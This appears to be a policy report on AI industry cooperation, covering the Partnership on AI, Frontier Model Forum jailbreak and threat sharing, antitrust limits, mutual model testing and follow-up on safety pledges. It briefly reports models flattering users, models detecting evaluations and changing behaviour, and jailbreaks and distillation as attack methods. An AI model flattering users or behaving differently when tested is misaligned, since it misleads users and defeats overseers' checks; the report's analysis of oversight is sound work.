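The AI Incident Database has continued since its connection with the Partnership ended. It launched publicly in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. A product manager about to release a translation service, for example, could search it and find the case of a man police reportedly arrested after software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". A representative of XPRIZE, another member, looked after the database from the start. A separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, later took it over and kept adding incidents. The handover was probably easier because the database had a clear purpose, a committed editor and volunteers who could send in reports without belonging to the Partnership.

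The framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI generates or alters, came out in February 2023. It covers consent, disclosure and transparency, with separate advice for those who build the tools, create the material or distribute it. Ten organisations supported it at first and 18 by the end of the year, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. Each supporter had to write a case study on how it applied the framework. The Partnership published 16 case studies in 2024, including one of its own, and a last round from Google and two civil society groups in 2025.

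Eighteen organisations reported on their own practices, which is more than most pledges achieve. But the companies chose their own examples, and their case studies may describe practices they would have adopted anyway. The reporting has now ended. The Partnership used the results for a general analysis and based a new programme on AI and human connection partly on this work. The framework remains available, but outsiders have no regular way to learn whether its supporters still follow it.

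The third product is guidance for companies that release foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. More than 50 organisations contributed to it before its release in October 2023. By the end of that year the Partnership counted more than ten endorsements and three citations by partners in their own work. It printed two endorsements in its annual report. Both may have been sincere, but they came from people who held positions at the Partnership. Joelle Pineau, a Meta executive, was vice-chair of its board, and Esha Bhandari of the ACLU sat on its AI safety committee.

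The Partnership planned to publish an updated version in 2024. Its report for that year instead describes a study of how to reduce risks from open models, which included a workshop with GitHub for more than 50 experts. In 2025 it published a progress report on how developers document the effects of their models after release, and the US standards agency NIST cited it. The Partnership has therefore continued to work on the subject, but through new publications rather than by maintaining a set of rules.

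The best evidence that a company changed its conduct comes from a less prominent project on the people who label and clean training data. In 2021 the Partnership held five workshops with more than 30 professionals, including staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, and published recommendations on these workers' conditions (Partnership on AI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021)). In November 2022 it announced that it had worked with DeepMind on tools for applying such advice. In its 2023 report, the Partnership credits OpenAI with committing to the Partnership's guidelines on data work while developing GPT-4.

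This is a plausible path from discussion to company policy, and it took about two years. However, the claim about OpenAI comes from the Partnership, which has an interest in showing results, and a commitment does not show that workers got better pay or safer work. A funder could check this fairly cheaply by asking DeepMind and OpenAI for their contracts with data suppliers from before and after the guidelines, and by interviewing some of the workers.

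### Reputation or slow work

The Partnership says it is growing. In 2025 it gained 13 partners, set up committees on Europe and on business use of AI, and published three reports on AI agents (Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*). In 2026 it marked its tenth anniversary with a timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*. Its 2025 partner list has about 140 names, including all the founding companies, but not Anthropic, Nvidia or xAI, three of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September.

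A sceptic would say that the Partnership has lasted because it asks so little of its members. Its guidance is free to read, so a company doesn't need to join to use it. In Olson's terms, the paying members need a selective incentive, and the most obvious one is being able to tell customers and officials that they belong. Members keep that benefit even if they ignore the guidance, because the Partnership rarely reveals which members contributed to a policy paper and doesn't publish a regular record of who follows its advice. If this is right, a large company pays a small sum for the good reputation that membership brings, and has no reason to leave or to change its practices.

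The more generous view is that some work needs a slow and inclusive forum. Four AI developers meeting in private would be badly placed to write rules on the treatment of data workers, and the public would have little reason to trust them. Broad discussion can also develop ideas for governments to use. Besides NIST, the US labour and state departments cited the Partnership's work in 2024. The foundations' larger share of its income is modest evidence for this view, because foundations gain less than AI companies do from appearing responsible. This funding also makes the Partnership less dependent on the companies it advises.

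The evidence so far favours the sceptic on company conduct. In ten years the Partnership has produced one fairly good example of changed practice, and there is no public case of a member giving up a profitable product because of its advice. The evidence for the generous view is stronger on public policy, although an agency that cited the Partnership might have made the same decision without it. Both views can be true, because low demands keep companies in the Partnership long enough for slow work to get done, but also limit what that work can require of them.

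A broad mandate suits a collaboration that needs public trust or input from people outside the industry. It suits secret or urgent work badly, because few companies would describe a dangerous weakness to 140 organisations. Google and Microsoft apparently recognised this limit, since they helped found the narrower Frontier Model Forum in 2023 while staying in the Partnership.

Founders who want a broad membership can still ask more of members than the Partnership does. They could let any organisation join the discussions but allow a company to call itself a supporter of a set of rules only while it reports on them annually. The synthetic media framework came close to this by requiring case studies. An outside reviewer could choose the examples companies report on and publish the names of those that stop reporting, so companies that ignored the rules would lose the reputation they had joined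 to gain. Some companies would refuse these terms, which would show the founders early on which ones had wanted only the reputation.

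## Letting rivals share sensitive information through the Frontier Model Forum

Unlike the Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum admits only frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and its founding mandate included secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. The members took another 20 months to sign an information-sharing agreement, partly because of competition law.

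### Six members and a research fund

In October 2023 the founders appointed Chris Meserole, who had run an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, as executive director. The same day, they announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the list of announcements in Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. In mid-2026 the four founders, Amazon and Meta were still the only members. SpaceXAI had not joined, nor had any start-up.

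The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, whereas the Partnership on AI is a charity. Trade associations may lobby freely, but Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that the Forum has a policy against it. The Forum's dependence on its largest payers is also harder to judge because a trade association, unlike the Partnership, doesn't have to report how much of its support comes from large donors. If the six members supplied all of the Forum's $3 million in revenue in equal shares, each paid about $500,000, which is too little for any of them to leave over.

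The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024. By June 2026, the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations, according to Meserole. Paying outside researchers is one of the easiest ways for rivals to collaborate, because no member has to reveal a secret and competition authorities have little reason to object. So although the fund survived the closure of the organization that first managed it, its survival is weak evidence that the same companies can keep exchanging secrets.

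### What the 2025 agreement allows

All six members signed the information-sharing agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that let people get round a model's safeguards, such as a jailbreak, a prompt that makes the model ignore them.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and how they work.
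- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon or acting without human control.

Sharing is voluntary, so a company can sign and never send anything.

Suppose a researcher at one member company finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to produce a nerve agent. The company can send the prompt to the other members, which check whether it works on their own models and train them to refuse it. They may use it only for purposes the agreement permits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, all related to safety or security, such as testing models and planning for incidents. A company may create training data from the prompt to close a safety gap, but it may not use the prompt to improve its model's general chemistry ability.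 This limit is probably hard to enforce, since the same engineers may do both kinds of work.

The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not published the agreement, so outsiders don't know whether a lawyer reviews each item, who inside a company may read it, or what happens to a member that misuses it.

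After finding a director, the Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what they could share and what legal protection they needed. Two more companies joined partway through. In December 2024, US competition authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which probably worried the lawyers.

Meanwhile, the Forum practised with less sensitive information. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Founders of similar schemes could do the same, so that members can test the contacts and procedures before they trust each other with secrets.

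### From jailbreaks to copied models

By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions on biology and computer security, where the same prompt can serve harmless or harmful purposes. It planned a trial with frontier developers outside its membership. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but, as in February, gave no counts or examples.

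The most specific account of an exchange is Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which reported in April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. In adversarial distillation, an operator sends a model huge numbers of questions, against its owner's terms, and trains another model on the answers. The copy gains many of the original's abilities but not its safeguards. The operator may spread the questions over thousands of accounts at several companies, so each company sees only part of the pattern.

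The cooperation was more limited than Bloomberg's headline suggests. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Meserole telling Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". Their caution is understandable, because competitors that agree to refuse particular customers may be organising an illegal boycott.

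Distillation also costs the members money, since a cheap copy can take their customers. They may have extended their cooperation to this problem sooner than to others because it threatened their sales. Equally specific cooperation on a danger that didn't threaten their sales would be better evidence of a commitment to public safety.

### Keeping warnings separate from official reports

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and participants can both give and receive information. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a specific event, often because a law requires it. In slides from that month, the Forum told a NIST workshop that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

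The main argument for separating sharing between companies from reporting to regulators is that companies would share less if a warning to other members could trigger a legal duty to report. A company might hesitate to describe a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't, if regulators would then investigate it. Aviation has a similar arrangement. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA rather than directly to the regulator that could punish them.

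Unlike the Forum's scheme, NASA's publishes many of the pilots' reports, with names removed, so outsiders can learn from them. If the Forum's members kept near misses to themselves, officials and smaller developers would learn nothing from them. The Forum also wants lawmakers to define reportable incidents narrowly, with advice from the companies that would have to report. A narrow definition could spare regulators many trivial reports, but it would also suit the companies.

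### What outsiders can check

| Public | Not public |
|---|---|
| The names of the six signatories | How many items each has sent or received |
| The three categories of information | Examples of what members decided not to share |
| The nine permitted uses | Whether anyone has broken the limits on use |
| Guidance based partly on shared material | Which safeguards a company changed as a result |

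The Forum could fill some of these gaps without revealing dangerous details, for example by publishing the typical time between a warning and a fix.

Outsiders could also test whether members share information. A researcher who finds ten jailbreaks that work on several companies' models could report them to only one member, then check each week whether they still work on the other companies' models. If the other members' models became resistant much sooner than a non-member's, the members were probably sharing. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because companies also find jailbreaks independently and members may have larger safety teams. The researcher would have to choose fairly harmless examples and tell every company after a few weeks.

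### Which exchanges competition law threatens

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. They condemn a few kinds of agreement without any weighing, chiefly those that fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to AI developers, and the risks look roughly like this:

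| Exchange or agreement | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, attackers' methods, near misses | Low | These reveal little about business plans |
| Shared safety tests | Low | Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint research |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Medium | Rivals may work out what is coming and when |
| Future prices or release dates | High | Rivals can adjust their plans without a formal deal |
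| A minimum price for the safest models | Very high | This is price fixing, even if the money pays for testing |
| A joint pause or delay | Very high | This limits output |

The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, can fall in the middle of this range. A company that warns its rivals that a new model can help design a virus also reveals that the model exists. The company can lower the risk by describing the danger without giving the model's size or release date.

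Joint pauses are the hardest case. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous abilities. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. A contract between the companies to pause is very risky. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. If a law required the pause, companies that obeyed it would be legally safe.

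A pause is only likely to hold if the companies commit to it, check on each other and penalise anyone who breaks it. But as Felstead points out, those measures would help prove in court that an agreement existed. Safety is also a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company would need years of litigation to find out.

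The potential damages are large. Suppose a six-month joint delay costs 10 million subscribers $1 a month each. They lose $60 million, but US courts triple damages in antitrust cases, so the companies would owe $180 million. Any one company could have to pay the whole sum.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies, accusing them of an illegal agreement, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. To win, they will have to show that the public replies were part of an agreement, since companies may lawfully follow a competitor's example. But even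 a weak case is expensive to defend, and no statement from the government could have prevented this one.

### Ways to reduce the risk

Companies have several ways to reduce their legal risk, and each has gaps:

| Method | Protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Review letter from the Justice Department | Says whether the department currently intends to sue | Often takes months and doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs |
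| Notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantees the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss | Doesn't cover agreements to restrict output |
| Exemption written into law | Protects against private suits as well as federal ones | Covers only what Congress lists, and can expire |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | Gives companies a defence if the government sponsors the agreement | The president must approve the process |
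| Independent intermediary | Can remove commercial details before passing on a warning | Gives no immunity |

The Justice Department can respond to a request for a review letter by saying that it doesn't intend to sue, saying that it will, or declining to say. Felstead suggests that AI developers may have avoided asking because the last response would leave them more exposed than before. A notice under the research act suits a planned project better than an urgent warning, because the companies need a contract first. The act also covers bodies that develop standards, which might help the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

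An intermediary such as the Forum is useful for routine exchanges because its staff can keep prices and release plans off the agenda, and can tell members about a dangerous ability without naming the company that found it. But an illegal agreement between rivals is still illegal if they make it through an intermediary. In 2015 an American appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised a price agreement among book publishers, although Apple had signed a separate contract with each of them.

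All of this concerns American law. The European Commission and other authorities apply their own rules, so a company that sells worldwide needs legal advice in several jurisdictions.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce US competition law, may offer new guidance. Their 2000 guidelines included safe zones, such as one for collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of a market, a limit the Forum's members together would presumably exceed. The agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). In November, most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI but thought that guidance or quick review letters would help. One noted that industries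 have often used safety as a cover for standards that weaken competition.

### Two measures before Congress

The closest model for an AI exemption is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. It probably covers some of what the Forum's members share, such as signs that someone is trying to break into their systems, but not a warning that a model can help make a biological weapon.

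Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, and it first expired at the end of September 2025. It has now lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A temporary measure keeps its protections in force until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). They hope to attach the extension to the annual defence bill, but *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a standoff of more than a year. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

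A collaboration that relies on this Act could therefore lose its legal protection because of an unrelated political dispute. Its members could prepare by agreeing in advance which exchanges they would continue if the Act lapsed. For example, sharing a jailbreak to protect users would still be fairly safe under ordinary law.

On 23 July 2026, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced an AI bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would exempt companies when they share information about six listed security risks, including weapons, loss of control over AI, and distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would also exempt agreements to delay or limit a model to reduce such a risk, if the companies first sent the Justice Department written notice.

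The bill's safeguards would require companies to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security, and companies that received information would need internal controls on its use. The department could also ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase the risks. But companies wouldn't have to wait for the department's approval before starting a joint delay, and the department would have to keep their notice secret. The public might never learn that several companies had agreed to hold back a model. The bill's information-sharing exemption also explicitly excludes price fixing, market division and boycotts, but the bill has no such list for joint delays. Congress could extend the list to delays and require a public summary of each notice, with dangerous details removed.

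An exemption faces opposition in Congress and the Trump administration. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration saw the companies' request as an attempt to protect their position.

### A real obstacle or an excuse

Employees of leading developers often say in private that their companies' lawyers prevent closer collaboration, according to an article in Just Security. People who helped develop the idea behind the AI bill wrote the article, so they have a stake in this explanation, but it is plausible. A company lawyer gains little by approving a call to a rival and may be blamed if it leads to a lawsuit. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the competition agencies found that lawyers had advised some companies against sharing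 threat information, and told companies that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing. Congress still thought the 2015 Act was necessary.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The antitrust lawyer Miller argues more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The companies also disagree with each other. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, while Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that companies don't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

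Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that legal risk isn't the main obstacle to sharing. In Gordon and colleagues' model, companies hold back information even without any legal barrier. In 2024 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported that, between 2020 and 2022, companies and agencies had sharply reduced the threat information they exchanged through a government service. The 2015 Act was in force throughout, so legal protection wasn't enough to prevent the decline.

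Antitrust risk is a convincing reason for AI companies not to agree on a joint delay, and a fairly good one for not acting together against customers who copy their models. It is a poor reason for not telling each other about a jailbreak, especially now that the Forum's members have an agreement their own lawyers helped write. When a company says that antitrust law prevents it from cooperating, a founder should ask which exchange of information it means and whether it has requested a review letter.

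### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. The models were already public, but the companies switched off some safeguards outside the models so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's rules well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more false statements.

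Anthropic tested o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It found that the reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. All the models from both companies except o3 were sometimes too ready to agree with users or flatter them.

The exercise produced useful criticism, and each company published some results that favoured its rival. But it came too late to affect the release of any of these models, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results appeared. Felstead also considered the restriction to public models a weakness.

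The exercise doesn't seem to have become routine. The companies called it a pilot, and it had no budget, permanent staff or date for another round. Just Security's account of cooperation between frontier developers, written about a year later, mentions the Forum but no further mutual testing. Such testing takes up skilled researchers' time and can give a competitor material for its advertising, which may have discouraged another round. Relations were also tense. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, although it promised to keep allowing safety tests. Antitrust law is an unlikely explanation, because shared tests of public models carry little legal risk.

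The Forum could turn this pilot into a yearly procedure. It could fix the dates in advance and draw lots to decide which member tests which, so that two companies couldn't agree to test each other leniently. Members could start with public models and move on to unreleased ones once they trusted the Forum's staff to keep release plans out of the reports. If the Forum also published the schedule, outsiders would notice when a company skipped its turn.

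## Following up a public pledge

OpenAI and Anthropic could let their mutual testing stop without breaking a promise, because they never set a date for a second round. Many public pledges have the same weakness. Executives sign them, but nobody at their companies then has a specific task with a deadline.

A pledge is more likely to lead to continuing work if it sets deadlines for duties specific enough that a failure would be clear, such as publishing a document. Someone outside the company then has to check whether it met them, and someone has to publish the results. There also has to be a meeting after the signing where companies that missed a deadline explain why. Without deadlines, a checker can only report that work is under way, and without another meeting, a bad result may have no consequences.

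The table scores six pledges on these points, with 1 if a feature is present, ½ if it is partly present and 0 if no public account mentions it. The scores are judgements, and they measure how far each pledge provides for follow-up, not the value of what the companies promised.

| Pledge | Named duties | Dates | Checker | Published results | Body that meets again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
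| White House, July 2023 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1½ |
| Munich, February 2024 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1½ |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 3 |
| White House, September 2026, with the dates added in December | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two pledges are only weeks old and may still gain some of these features.

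### The Munich accord and the 2024 elections

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, twenty companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They included makers of AI tools, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, and operators of social networks, such as Meta, TikTok, Snap and X. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also signed, and several other companies joined later. The accord covered realistic fake audio, images and video of candidates and election officials, as well as false information about how to vote.

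The companies made eight commitments, which ran to the end of 2024. They would develop tools to reduce the risk, assess their own models, seek to detect deceptive content on their platforms and seek to deal with it appropriately. They would also share what they learned with each other, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and support public awareness. Because the companies promised only to "seek" to detect deceptive content, a company can meet that commitment by trying, even if it misses many fakes.

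That August, X's chatbot, Grok, gained an image generator that readily produced realistic pictures of the presidential candidates. Elon Musk controlled both X and xAI, the company that developed Grok, but only X had signed the accord. No body existed to decide whether X had broken its promise.

Some companies published figures after the US election. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the vote. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections. Neither figure measures how much deceptive content got through. OpenAI's leaves out requests that succeeded or that people took to other tools, and Meta's leaves out fakes that the fact-checkers never saw.

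The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the companies' follow-up in February 2025. It found that their reporting was uneven and mostly covered policies and tools rather than measured results. The accord had no common reporting requirement and no independent check, so the public largely had to rely on the companies' own accounts. AI fakes affected the 2024 elections less than many people had feared, but nobody can say how much the accord contributed to that.

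The accord had no procedure for renewal when its commitments ran out. The work that continued was run by a separate organisation, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft and others founded in 2021. It maintains a technical standard for attaching a signed record of origin to an image or video. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee during 2024. The coalition has its own members and rules, so its work didn't depend on an election or on the accord. Work begun under a short-term pledge is more likely to continue if the pledge assigns each task to an organisation that will still exist when the pledge expires.

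### The 2023 White House commitments and how researchers scored them

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September and Apple in July 2024, for a total of 16. They promised to:

- test models before release, including with outside experts;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
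- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do;
- study the risks to society;
- use AI to help with society's greatest problems.

The commitments had no deadline, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. One commitment was to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Five days later, four of the companies announced the Frontier Model Forum, which has lasted.

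The government also made part of the pledge a legal duty. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Executive orders are a quick way to turn a pledge into a rule, but a new president can revoke them as quickly. President Trump revoked this one on his first day in office in January 2025.

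Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into specific indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was about 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

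These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. Suppose a rubric has 20 items. One company does 16 of them but publishes evidence for only eight, while another does ten and documents them all. The first company does more but scores 40 per cent, while the second scores 50. This problem is worst for security, because a detailed account of a company's defences can help a thief. Some of the zeros for protecting weights therefore probably reflect secrecy rather than neglect. A company could avoid this by paying an outside firm to inspect its defences and publishing only the conclusion.

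When commitments are vague, researchers have to decide what counts as keeping them, so a different team could write a stricter rubric and get lower scores from the same evidence. Commitments written for developers of large models are also hard to apply to companies that mainly build products on other companies' models. Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments and asked companies to publish verifiable accounts of how they meet them.

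Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judges AI developers' voluntary commitments as a system of oversight rather than scoring each company. The paper rates six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to these commitments, on a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing". To rate highly for accountability, a system must let outsiders observe a company's conduct, require the company to justify it to a competent body, and allow that body to impose consequences. A study like Wang and colleagues' provides some of the observation, but it can't require a justification or impose consequences. Rost made all the ratings alone and treats the findings as hypotheses. The ratings also can't establish whether voluntary commitments are weak because the AI systems are hard to oversee or because the companies designed the commitments that way.

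### The Seoul deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, were more specific and set a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would identify severe risks, at what threshold a risk would become intolerable, and what the company would do as a model approached that threshold. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

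The signatories came from more countries than the companies that made the White House commitments. They included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China, as well as the main American developers. Four more companies signed later. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks.

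The deadline seems to have had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks before the Seoul summit, but Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. Some might have done so anyway, but so many companies are unlikely to have chosen the same fortnight by chance.

xAI published only a draft, on the first day of the Paris summit, and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed when that date passed in May 2025, and xAI published the final version in August. The case shows both the value of a date and its limits. Outsiders could see that xAI was late, but none of the other signatories did anything about it. The summits were a poor substitute for a body that checks. The governments met again in Paris and then in New Delhi in February 2026, but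 neither summit went through the signatories one by one.

A company can keep the promise to publish and still produce a weak document. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices in the 12 frameworks would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by copying rivals. These percentages measure the quality of the plans, so they can't be compared with those of Wang and colleagues, who assessed whether companies had done what they promised.

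Neither study could settle the dispute over whether Google broke a promise with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025, describing this first version as experimental, and published the first report on its safety tests about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They and Google disagreed partly about whether making an experimental model available to the public counts as releasing it. A pledge that defined "release" would have prevented that disagreement.

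### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 began the week before, when Mark Zuckerberg of Meta talked to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported the conversation. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg sent a draft to the other executives, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support and helped shape the text with administration officials. The companies regulated by the accord therefore wrote much of it themselves, in about a week.

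The signatories were Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and President Trump. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments and belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

The document is one page long. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its four commitments, which the signatories call layers:

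1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models during training and use. They cover computer security, biological and chemical threats, and whether the models break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
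4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The accord's structure is sensible and resembles the one large companies use for their financial accounts. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with rules that apply to every company, whereas an AI auditor under the accord would check whether a company's own controls work as the company intended. A company with weak controls that work perfectly could therefore pass an audit that a company with ambitious controls that sometimes fail would not. A common standard might come from the companies' meetings or from the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

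Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Tests alone could therefore give a misleadingly good result, and auditors would also need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

The accord has no penalties. Trump described it as "morally binding" and, according to Singh (2026), in *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document*, as "almost like a Constitution in a way". Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered. The computer scientist Robin Jia told Rugaber and colleagues that people were putting too much faith in self-policing. Rugaber and colleagues also pointed out that the companies were already doing or had promised some of what they signed.

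At the signing, the accord would have scored 2 in the table, because it had no dates and its only follow-up was a promise to meet and Trump's idea of a committee. The committee soon became a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. On 4 October Trump named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead it (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

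On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will build technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
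| Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene the board committee that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

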